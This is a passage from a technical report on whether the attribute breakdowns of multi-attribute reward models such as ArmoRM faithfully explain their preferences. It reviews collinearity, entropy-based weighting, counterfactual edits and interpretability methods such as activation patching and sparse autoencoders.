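Such a network has particular difficulty with a problem that appears only in the response. For example, a user might ask for tips on cleaning a bathroom and get an answer that recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, which produces toxic gas. The prompt looks harmless, so a gating network could reasonably give safety a weight of only 0.02. Even if the dangerous answer scored 0.9 lower on safety than a safe one, its total would drop by only 0.018. If it scored 0.05 higher on helpfulness, with a weight of 0.5, it would gain 0.025 and be preferred. Wang and colleagues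 designed the gating network so that safety could count for more when a prompt invites an unsafe response, but a request for cleaning tips doesn't invite one.

Training also never compares the weights with people's priorities, because the only feedback is which response won. A developer could now make that comparison using HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset in which annotators compared two responses to each prompt and wrote down why they preferred one. The developer could find the attribute that contributed most to each of the model's preferences and count how often annotators gave the same reason. People's stated reasons can be rationalisations, so a mismatch wouldn't prove the model wrong, but frequent mismatches would undermine the claim that it weighs attributes as people do.

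A test that needs even less compute would be to train the gating network ten times from different random starting points, at under ten minutes per run. If all ten versions were about equally accurate but the credit for the same preferences went to different attributes, that credit would depend more on the starting point than on the responses.

### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Collinearity is one reason many models can fit the same data almost equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) studied the consequences of this effect in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They define a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose expected error is at most a small amount ε above that of a reference model.

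They measure how much a model relies on a variable by scrambling that variable, so that it carries no information about the outcome, and dividing the new error by the original error. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling it doubles the error. Their "model class reliance" is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the Rashomon set.

To apply this to the two invented models with opposite weights, suppose that people's overall rating of a response is the average of its rescaled helpfulness and correctness, plus a random error with a variance of 0.25. No model can then have an average squared error below 0.25.

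| | Helpfulness-heavy model | Correctness-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Error after scrambling helpfulness | 1.847 | 0.293 |
| Reliance on helpfulness | 6.9 | 1.1 |

Both models are within 0.02 of the best possible error, so both belong to the Rashomon set for ε = 0.02. One depends heavily on the helpfulness score, and the other barely depends on it. Each reliance figure correctly describes its own model, but neither measures how much people value helpfulness, which by construction counts as much as correctness.

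If the goal is to predict a reward model's scores, an explanation only has to describe that model. But developers also offer the weights as a way to learn what people prefer and to check that a model decides as people do, and for those purposes the other models in the Rashomon set matter.

The range can also be informative. Fisher and colleagues used it to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and whose formula is secret. They examined many models that imitate its scores and concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. A similar audit of a reward model could look for every set of weights that predicts preferences almost as well as the best one. If all of them gave verbosity a substantial positive effect, the finding that preferences depend on verbosity would hold for any of those sets.

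The choice of attributes can vary as well as their weights. In *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez (2022) built a small artificial dataset that seven different sets of yes-or-no concepts classify accurately. Their method generates many accurate models, picks 20 that differ as much as possible and lets an expert choose the explanation that makes most sense. The best versions of the method found six of the seven sets, and some found only one. Showing people the alternatives is more honest than presenting one as the answer, but the expert chooses by plausibility, so the choice can't show which explanation is faithful.

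### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument about attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some words in its input more weight than others. In the text classifiers that Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined, the network turns each word t into a vector h_t and gives it a weight α_t. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The prediction depends on the weighted sum

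Σ α_t·(θ · h_t)

where θ is a fixed list of multipliers. Each word's contribution is therefore a weight times a score, as in ArmoRM. People often read the weights alone as showing which words mattered.

Jain and Wallace tested that reading in two ways. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on the model's gradients and the other on how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. The match was weak for networks that read text in both directions. The average rank correlation with the gradient measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets.

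They then looked for different weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Other weights emphasised "was", and the model still gave the review a 0.01 chance of being positive. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this argument assumes an explanation must be the only one possible. They also proposed harder tests, one of which checks whether the weights are useful to a separate, simpler network. The substitute weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, which suggests that the learned weights carry real information. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that researchers should be extremely careful about drawing conclusions from attention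 weights, but that the weights can help show when a model focuses on the wrong parts of its input.

Part of this carries over to gating networks. Jain and Wallace found much higher correlations with the gradient measure, from 0.48 to 0.84, in simple networks that process each word separately. In the networks that process the whole text, every word's vector also contains information about its neighbours, so moving weight from one word to another changes little. Attribute scores have the same problem when they all reflect overall quality. If every head gives A about 0.8 and B about 0.6, A wins by about 0.2 under any weights that add up to 1.

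However, adding the gating network raised ArmoRM's accuracy on RewardBench, so the network must have learned something useful from the prompts. Its output, like attention weights, is probably more useful for finding what to investigate than for establishing which attribute decided a preference. For example, the large weight on code complexity for a question about synonyms is a good reason to inspect that head.

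### Sharing out the credit

Some of these problems have partial remedies, the simplest of which is to report overlapping attributes as a group. Collinearity makes it hard to divide weight between helpfulness and correctness, but the data determine their combined weight quite well. For two rescaled scores with correlation r, the variance of the estimated difference between the weights is (1 + r) / (1 − r) times the variance of their estimated sum. At r = 0.943 this ratio is 34, so the standard error of the difference is almost six times that of the sum. The data can therefore support an explanation such as "A won mainly on helpfulness and correctness, not on style", though it is less detailed than developers would like.

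Averaging weights over many prompts can also reveal broad patterns, even if the weights on any one prompt are unreliable. If a gating network consistently gave safety more weight on dangerous requests than on maths problems, that would be evidence that it had learned a sensible distinction. The evidence would be stronger if the safety score overlapped little with the other scores and the comparison used weight times spread.

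Another approach divides the overlapping credit by a rule. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to split the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them, averages what each attribute adds over every order in which the attributes could join. Relative-weight methods use different mathematics for the same purpose. In the original HelpSteer ratings, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness and coherence alone explains 40.3%. If the two together explain 73.0%, their Shapley shares are

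correctness: (72.7 + (73.0 − 40.3)) / 2 = 52.7 points

coherence: (40.3 + (73.0 − 72.7)) / 2 = 20.3 points

The shares for correctness and coherence add up to 73.0, and neither depends on which attribute an analyst enters first. But coherence gets 28% of the credit even though it adds almost nothing once correctness is known. Splitting the overlap equally is a convention that no data could show to be right.

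The convention also removes information that a user might need. For the two models with opposite weights, it gives helpfulness 54% of the credit in the helpfulness-heavy model and 46% in the correctness-heavy one. That is a fair summary for ordinary responses, which the models rank almost identically, but it would be badly misleading for the friendly answer with a false premise, which one model scores at 0.8 and the other at −0.8.

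### Setting weights by entropy

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does not fit weights to preferences. Its reward model scores responses on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and not encouraging violence. Llama3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule from 0 to 1, and the reward model's heads learned to predict those ratings.

The weights come from the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is low when most responses get the same rating and high when the ratings are spread evenly. If p(z) is the share of responses that get rating z, then

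H = −Σ p(z)·log p(z)

and the weight of rule k is

w_k = e^(−H_k/2) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/2)

Rules with lower entropy get higher weights, but the differences are fairly mild. If the judge scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the largest possible weight would be 3.3 times the smallest.

Li and colleagues adopted this formula because rules with high entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one preference dataset and −0.96 on another. They then used RewardBench's safety tasks to compare several ways of combining the same ten scores.

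| Weights | Accuracy on safety tasks |
|---|---|
| One rule picked at random | 76.4 |
| Random weights | 84.2 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 |
| Gating network like ArmoRM's | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 88.5 |

ENCORE did best without any extra training, but most of its lead over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4 to 91.9. No other task improved by more than 2 points. With a second backbone, ENCORE also beat equal weights, 83.1 to 77.7, but that result looks unreliable. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same work, lists identical scores on all five tasks for a different experiment but gives their average as 87.3, so at least one of the two rows must contain an error.

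The table also illustrates the Rashomon effect. Random weights came within 1.8 points of a trained gating network, although the attributes' contributions would be quite different under each.

Li and colleagues call ENCORE highly interpretable because its weighting "clearly reveals the relative importance and reliability of different safety rules". Anyone with the ratings can easily check the weights by recomputing them, and the weights don't change between training runs, whereas fitted weights might. But a rule that gave every response the same rating would have an entropy of zero, and so the largest weight, while contributing nothing to any preference.

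In the extended version, Li and colleagues acknowledge this case but consider it unlikely with a capable judge. They say constant ratings might reflect real confidence that every response satisfies the rule. Even if so, a rule that every response satisfies can't explain why one response beat another. Nearly constant ratings are also common. For example, 89% of the SummEval summaries mentioned earlier got the top mark for consistency. Under ENCORE's formula, a rating like that would get at least 1.7 times the weight of one spread evenly over five marks, even though at least 79% of random pairs would tie on it.

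The theorem behind the method has the same gap. Under the theorem, if a developer starts the weights near zero and fits them to preferences, a "maximally entropic" rule ends up with almost no weight. But the proof assumes that such a rule's ratings don't distinguish better responses from worse ones, and high entropy doesn't imply that. A rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and still give the preferred response the higher rating every time. By the proof's reasoning, the weight of a constant rule would also stay near zero, because the rule never separates two responses, but ENCORE would give it the top weight.

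Entropy also ignores the direction of the ratings. If the judge misread a rule and swapped its high and low ratings, the rule would favour the worse response, but its entropy and weight would stay the same. The strong correlations are evidence that this seldom happened with these ten rules and this judge, but you could not detect it from the weight.

ENCORE also ignores overlap between its rules, because it computes each rule's weight from that rule's ratings alone. Its ten rules include preventing discrimination, avoiding toxic language and rejecting hate speech, and many offensive responses would break all three. Each rule gets its full weight, so abusive language counts up to three times. Li and colleagues chose the ten rules from a pool of 100 with GPT-4's help, and a different selection would have changed how much abuse matters relative to privacy, even with the same ratings.

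## When a response is edited, do the scores change as the explanation predicts?

Even accurate heads and sensible weights don't show why a model preferred one response, because two existing responses usually differ in many ways. The answer with more factual errors is often also worse formatted, so a "correctness" head that responded only to formatting would often still give it the lower score. The pair test described earlier reduces this problem by using existing responses whose ratings differ on only one attribute, but those responses may also differ in ways that nobody rated.

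We can test the explanation by changing only one thing in a response and running both versions through the model. Any change in the scores must come from the edit, and we can compare it with the change we would expect from the attribute names and weights.

### A wrong oven temperature

Suppose a user asks what Celsius temperature to use for an American cake recipe that calls for 350 °F, and a clear, friendly answer gives about 177 °C. An editor changes 177 to 277 and nothing else. At that temperature the cake will burn, but the answer is the same length and just as easy to follow.

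People then rate both versions. Suppose the edit lowers their helpfulness rating by 1.5 points and their correctness rating by 2, and doesn't change their coherence rating. With the weights from the first invented table (0.5 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.2 for coherence), the total should fall by 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 1.35. The table shows this prediction next to two invented models with faulty heads.

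| Attribute | Weight | Faithful model | Leaky model | Blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Coherence | 0.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | | −1.35 | −1.35 | −0.08 |

The leaky model's total falls by exactly the right amount, so it would pass a test of the total alone. But its coherence score drops by 1.2 although no sentence became less clear, and its correctness score drops too little. We would see this pattern if all three heads partly measured overall quality. The model's breakdown of the 1.35 gap between the two versions would wrongly attribute 0.24, or 18%, to coherence.

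The blind model barely reacts to the error. Its correctness head may have learned to respond to a confident tone instead.

Diagnosing either fault takes more than one edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a language model may react to any change in its input, so researchers should compare the effect of a targeted edit with that of a harmless one. In the oven example, the editor could replace "about" with "roughly". If that also lowered the coherence score by 1.2, the head would be unstable, and the drop seen with the wrong temperature would be weak evidence of leakage.

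Stability alone doesn't show that a score is valid either, since a judge that never changes its verdict is perfectly stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes its verdict after one that should. It tests seven AI judges on whether scientific claims go beyond the evidence, using edits such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When compared at similar levels of stability, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. If attribute heads behave like these judges, failing to respond to relevant edits may be as common a fault as leakage.

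Inserted errors may also be too easy to detect. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared wrong answers that language models produced naturally with wrong answers from models told to include subtle factual errors, and found the natural ones harder for reward models. A reward model that catches an inserted error such as 277 °C could therefore still miss the mistakes chatbots make naturally.

### Rewriting a response twice

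A one-digit edit can change whether an answer is correct, but making the answer more positive or more complex means rewriting much of it. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite responses, with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else. They wanted to estimate the average treatment effect, which is how much the reward would change on average if a response gained the attribute and otherwise stayed the same.

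The naive method compares the average reward of responses that have the attribute with the average reward of those that don't. Comparing each response with its rewritten version is better, but GPT-4o, which does the rewriting, changes more than the attribute. To show this, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, so that the first letter, which shouldn't affect reward, was correlated with typos, which should.

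One review that began with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

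RATE makes this comparison for every response. Write R for the reward, Re(y, 1) for response y rewritten to have the attribute, and Re(y, 0) for y rewritten to lack it. If y has the attribute to begin with, its estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If y lacks the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The estimate for the whole dataset is the average of these differences. Neither formula uses the original response's score, because the original is the only version that GPT-4o hasn't tidied up.

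Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unintended changes must be equally likely in both directions. For example, GPT-4o must fix typos as often when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. Second, the reward must be the sum of a part that depends on the unintended changes and a part that doesn't. The part that depends on them then has the same average in both rewrites and cancels out in the subtraction.

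The difference this makes can be large. The paper's appendix lists ArmoRM's total scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, with each answer rewritten to be longer or shorter and then rewritten back. Averaging those scores gives three estimates of how much being longer raises the reward:

| Method | Estimated effect of length on ArmoRM's total |
|---|---|
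| Naive average of the originals | +0.014 |
| One rewrite | +0.019 |
| Two rewrites (RATE) | +0.002 |

An effect of 0.019 matters on ArmoRM's scale, where a response that scores 0.01 higher can have a 73% chance of being preferred. One of the eight answers, about the history of shooting games, was written without capital letters. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o made it longer and tidier, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the apparent reward for length was probably for tidiness.

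Eight answers are too few for a precise estimate, but the full results show the same pattern. Across several reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may come mostly from naive measurement.

They also tested how correlated attributes affect the estimates, using ArmoRM and about 5,150 HelpSteer responses. They sampled the responses so that the correlation between helpfulness and complexity ranged from none to perfect, where every helpful response was complex and every unhelpful one was simple. ArmoRM did not change, so a good estimate of its sensitivity to helpfulness should have stayed the same. The naive estimate rose as the correlation grew, while RATE's stayed nearly constant.

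Rewriting twice works less well when the first rewrite destroys something that the second can't restore. One HelpSteer response, about treatments for anxiety, scored 0.164. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by cutting it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o only asked for more details, and the result scored 0.040. For this response, RATE's formula implies that helpfulness *lowers* the reward by 0.007. Correctness has the same problem, since a rewriter can repair an error only if it knows the right answer. Changing a single digit is a better test of correctness because it has almost no side effects for a second rewrite to cancel.

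Reber and colleagues looked only at ArmoRM's total score, but anyone repeating the experiment could also record all 19 attribute scores for each version of a response, with almost no extra computation. Every version gets the same weights, so the weighted effects on the attribute scores would add up exactly to the effect on the total. The experiment would then test whether rewriting for helpfulness mainly changed the helpfulness scores.

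### Edits that reverse a preference

RATE estimates an average over many responses, whereas a user of attribute scores often wants to know why A beat B in one particular case. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, address that question by editing both responses. They use 15 attributes:

- avoiding an answer, appropriateness, assertiveness, clarity, coherence
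- complexity, correctness, engagement, harmlessness, helpfulness
- informativeness, neutrality, relevance, sensitivity (handling of private information), verbosity

For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response. It then rewrites the response around those words, making the winning response worse on that attribute or the losing one better. An edit that reverses the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is called a semifactual. In one example from the paper, a student asks for advice about exams. Making the winning answer vague lowers its reward, but it still wins. Making it encourage cheating reverses the preference. For that comparison, the model's preference depended more on harmlessness than on helpfulness.

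The method can't always find a counterfactual. It found at least one for each response in 80% of comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness, in 69% from a dataset about harmlessness, and in only 33% from HelpSteer2, whose responses are much longer.

Jiang and colleagues then counted how often the edits for each attribute reversed the preferences of three small reward models, two based on DeBERTa and one on Pythia. On the harmlessness data, edits to harmlessness, avoidance of an answer, sensitivity and neutrality reversed the newer DeBERTa model's preferences most often. When the researchers edited the winning responses, this model's ranking of the attributes correlated at only 0.16 with the older DeBERTa model's and 0.10 with Pythia's, while those two rankings correlated at 0.68 with each other. The newer DeBERTa model was the only one trained on harmlessness data, so its different ranking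 is good evidence that the edits detect real differences between models.

The edits also showed that two models can agree for different reasons. Both DeBERTa models preferred a response that declined to give out private information about a phone number. The older model reversed its preference when an edit made that response less appropriate, assertive or relevant. Only the edits for sensitivity and informativeness reversed the newer model's preference, so that preference depended much more on privacy.

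The reward models sometimes preferred rude replies. When GPT-4o edited replies to be less appropriate, it often inserted "the hell", as in "What the hell do you mean?" Across 110 such pairs, Pythia gave the rude version a higher reward 75% of the time, and the DeBERTa models did so 51% and 56% of the time. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters still preferred it in 30% and 15% of pairs.

But an edit's label can be as misleading as a head's. In a comparison about betting on dog fights, GPT-4o edited the losing answer five times, to improve its appropriateness, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and relevance in turn, and argued against the betting every time. The reward rose after each edit, but that can't show which of the five attributes the reward model responds to. He et al. also applied the two-way editing test described earlier to the contrastive method, and only 19% to 23%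 of its explanations passed, well below the rate for GPT-4o's direct guesses.

### The missing test of attribute heads

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have edited responses and reported how each head of a multi-attribute reward model changed. Researchers have made many such edits, but they have measured only a single reward or preference:

- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrites responses twice, much as RATE does, to add features such as jargon. It then compares the models' preferences with those of people who judged 100 examples per feature.
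- *DynaCF* (2026) strips out formatting, verbosity and tone while keeping the content, then measures how far the gap between two rewards moves and whether the preference flips.

The software in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) can examine ArmoRM's 19 heads separately, but Nadaf tests it on existing RewardBench pairs and on changes to the model's internal activations, which the next section covers.

The closest test used AI judges, not reward models. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, edited each of 1,000 texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways. GPT-3.5 then scored every version on 11 criteria. Forty human annotators checked a sample to establish which criteria each edit should affect. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell after three of the edits.

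| Edit | Criterion it targets | Fall in that criterion | Fall in coherence | Fall in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.91 | 2.80 |
| Misspell words | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 1.16 | 3.27 |
| Swap the order of sentences | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

A fluency score should fall when words are misspelled, but neither fluency nor coherence should fall much when a well-written summary gets a fact wrong. The coherence score fell 19 times as far for a false statement as for scrambled sentences, so it responded to an error it should have mostly ignored and largely missed one it should have caught. GPT-4's scores responded to more of the relevant changes, but also responded more to irrelevant ones. Telling the models to rely only on the stated criterion brought small, unstable improvements.

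Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found judges giving similar scores across criteria when a response was objectively weaker on some of them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the response fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. This should reverse the verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma, Google's open model, and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures but probably not most.

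This matters for rewards built from written criteria, and for heads like ArmoRM's that learned from AI ratings. It doesn't show how the heads would respond, because a head trained to imitate ratings across thousands of responses might smooth out some of a judge's mistakes or add others.

### Attributes that don't change separately

One objection to testing a single attribute at a time is that an edit may unavoidably change others. A wrong oven temperature makes an answer less helpful as well as less correct, so a helpfulness score that falls along with the correctness score may be accurate. If no edit can change correctness alone, it seems that no edit can expose leakage between the two scores.

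But the test doesn't require every other head's score to stay the same. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal edit as one that changes an attribute, lets that change have its normal effects on other attributes, and holds everything else fixed. The paper treats perfect edits as unattainable for text and uses language models to approximate them. Hu and colleagues follow a similar rule and expect each edit to lower the scores for its target criterion and any broader criterion that includes it. So the faithful model in the oven example loses 1.5 points on helpfulness and none on coherence.

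The objection does expose a mistake in how people read the breakdown. They treat correctness's contribution as the whole effect of fixing errors, when fixing errors can also raise helpfulness. In the invented comparison at the start of the report, raising B's correctness by 1.2 points closed only 0.36 of A's 0.51 lead, so fact-checking seemed unable to put B ahead. Suppose that each point of correctness also brings 0.75 points of helpfulness, as in the oven example. B's helpfulness then rises by 0.9, which adds another 0.45 to its total, and B wins by 0.30. Every head could be accurate and this would still happen. A developer who wants to know what fact-checking would achieve should measure the change in the total after real corrections.

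Well-chosen edits can also help separate a genuine consequence from leakage. Suppose the oven answer mentions that the Fahrenheit scale dates from 1724. Changing the date to 1824 introduces an error that hardly matters to someone baking a cake. The correctness score should fall for both the wrong date and the wrong temperature, though perhaps by different amounts. The helpfulness score should fall much further for the wrong temperature. If it falls equally for both, the helpfulness head is probably detecting errors in general rather than their effect on the user.

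Human ratings of the edited versions show how much each score should fall. But if a change in one attribute also affects people's ratings of the others (a halo effect), a head that responds to the wrong attributes could look faithful. Having different people rate each attribute, without seeing the original, would reduce this risk.

Some attributes can't sensibly be edited in some responses. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled to give a negative tone to a neutral question about folding clothes, and produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". Code complexity can't be edited in an answer about baking either, which makes ArmoRM's score for it a useful control. The oven answer contains no code before or after 177 is changed to 277, so a substantial change in its code complexity score would be leakage, even if correctness and helpfulness are closely linked.

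## What do methods that ignore the attribute names find?

Editing responses to change a named attribute, such as correctness, tests only the attributes researchers chose in advance, so it will probably miss anything else that affects the reward. Some researchers instead work without a list of attributes. They trace a reward back through the model's layers, break the model's internal activity into thousands of unnamed features, or score every possible one-word answer and look at the ranking.

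### Which layers produce the score?

Nadaf used the reward-lens software to compare ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. Both have 32 layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between words, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Every part adds its output to a running vector, and the reward head reads the finished vector at the end of the response. If f_0 is the vector before the first layer, and a_n and m_n are the outputs of the two parts of layer n, then

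f = f_0 + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_32 + m_32

The head multiplies f by a fixed list of multipliers w, so the reward splits into one term for each part:

w · f = w · f_0 + w · a_1 + w · m_1 + … + w · a_32 + w · m_32

(This sum leaves out one step, in which the model rescales f just before the head uses it.) Splitting the score this way is called attribution, and it resembles the attribute breakdown, with layers in place of qualities. In both models, the last feed-forward part was among the ten largest terms for at least 192 of every 200 response pairs. Attribution therefore suggests that the score comes mostly from the end of the network.

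Activation patching tests whether the reward depends on a part of the model by changing that part's output. Nadaf ran a reward model on the preferred and the rejected response and saved every part's output. Nadaf then reran the model on the preferred response, replacing one part's output with the one saved from the rejected response. If the reward changes a lot, it depends on that part.

If attribution reliably showed what the reward depends on, the two methods would rank the 64 parts similarly. The table shows their rank correlation.

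| Pair taken from | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward parts had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but almost no effect when patched. The largest patching effects, 30.31 and 11.53, came from the feed-forward parts of the first two layers. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts can compensate for a late part, but no later part can recover what an early part loses.

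That can't be the whole explanation, because nothing comes after the last feed-forward part to compensate for it. The way the software lines up the two responses may matter more, since it copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, the position that the head reads stays untouched, so swapping the last feed-forward part can't change the reward. In the early layers, the swap gives the twelfth word of one response the activations of the twelfth word of the other, which may scramble the text for every later layer. An effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between the responses in that group, so the patched activity probably resembled neither response.

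Each correlation also comes from a single pair of responses, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They don't carry over to attribute contributions either, because the attribute heads are the last step before the total. Deleting one head's term therefore changes the total by exactly that head's contribution. It is still uncertain which properties of the text change each head's score.

### Do different qualities use different parts of the model?

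Another of Nadaf's results favours ArmoRM. Nadaf sorted about 695 RewardBench pairs into groups for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and found the ten parts of each model with the largest attributions in each group. Any two of Skywork's lists shared nine or ten parts, while any two of ArmoRM's shared six to eight. The overlap, which is the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 for Skywork and from 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM.

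If ArmoRM's backbone detected only one general kind of quality, we would expect it to rely on the same parts in every group. The lower overlap suggests that it processes, say, safety and correctness somewhat differently, which is necessary for the attribute heads to measure different things.

But the groups contain different pairs of responses, not the outputs of different heads. Nadaf replaced ArmoRM's 19 heads with their average and left out the gating network, so the analysis treated all four groups the same way. Any specialisation must therefore come from the backbone, which ArmoRM took unchanged from FsfairX, a model that outputs a single score. Running the same analysis on FsfairX would show whether the lower overlap has anything to do with attribute scores. Skywork is a weaker comparison because it had different training data and started from a later version of Llama.

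Nadaf also used contrasting responses to find a direction in each model's activations for each of six named concepts, such as formality and agreement. Adding any of the six directions to Skywork's activations raised the reward almost linearly. Two of the concepts, confidence and hedging, are close to opposites, yet their directions raised the reward by similar amounts, 0.77 and 0.71 per unit. Both directions probably contain something besides the concept, perhaps a general feature of well-written answers, so directions can be mislabelled just as heads can.

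### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the internals of 54 small single-score reward models. They trained three kinds of reward model from each of six language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. One kind was trained on comparisons about helpfulness, one on comparisons about harmlessness and one on both. They repeated each training run with three random seeds.

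The models trained on both often lost what the specialists had learned. They correctly answered an average of 62% of the safety benchmark items and 57% of the helpfulness items that at least one specialist got right.

To find out why, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activity on each objective's data. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero in the harmless models cut accuracy on safety tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Setting the helpfulness neurons to zero in the helpful models cut accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on safety tasks by about 5 points.

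"Refusal" would be a better name than "harmlessness" for what these models learned and for their harmlessness neurons. The harmless models scored 98.7% on prompts that a chatbot should refuse, but only 5.8% on prompts that merely sound dangerous and deserve an answer. Without those neurons, they scored 27 points higher on the prompts that merely sound dangerous and 27 points lower on the prompts they should refuse.

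The helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. In the mixed models, removing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons specific to either objective lowered them by at most 1.2 points. The shared group was larger, roughly twice the size of each specific group if the two original sets were equally big, but that isn't enough to explain the whole difference in effect.

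Tanwar and Atanasova then patched the shared neurons of the mixed models, first with activations from the helpful model and then from the harmless one. They scored each task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. Safety tasks averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two objectives seem to compete there. Helpfulness tasks averaged only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is weak evidence of conflict.

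In these small models, much of the computation happens in neurons that contribute to both helpfulness and safety scores, even though a breakdown with a separate row for each suggests two separate mechanisms. Attribute heads can still be accurate, because two heads can read different information from the same neurons by weighting them differently. But a developer can't assume that training a backbone to be more sensitive to safety will leave its helpfulness scores unchanged.

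### Thousands of features without names

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to untangle them. It re-expresses a vector of activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once, and learns by rebuilding the original vector from those few. If x is the activation vector, then

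z = TopK(W·(x − b))

x̂ = D·z + b

where W, D and b are learned numbers, TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Ideally, each feature in z then responds to one recognisable thing.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model on such features, called SARM. (This is not the team behind SMORM.) They first trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last position of each sentence in ordinary web text. They then discarded the layers above the middle, froze the autoencoder and trained the remaining layers and a linear head on preference pairs. The reward is

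R = Σ w_i·z_i

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the sum covers 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. Annotators don't have to rate any attributes. ArmoRM starts with attribute names taken from the ratings, but SARM's features are named after training. Zhang and colleagues collected texts that activated each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common.

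| GPT-4o's label | Weight | One of the texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | The last step of a calculation of molar mass |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An offer to help with any other questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | A description of services that steal credit card details |

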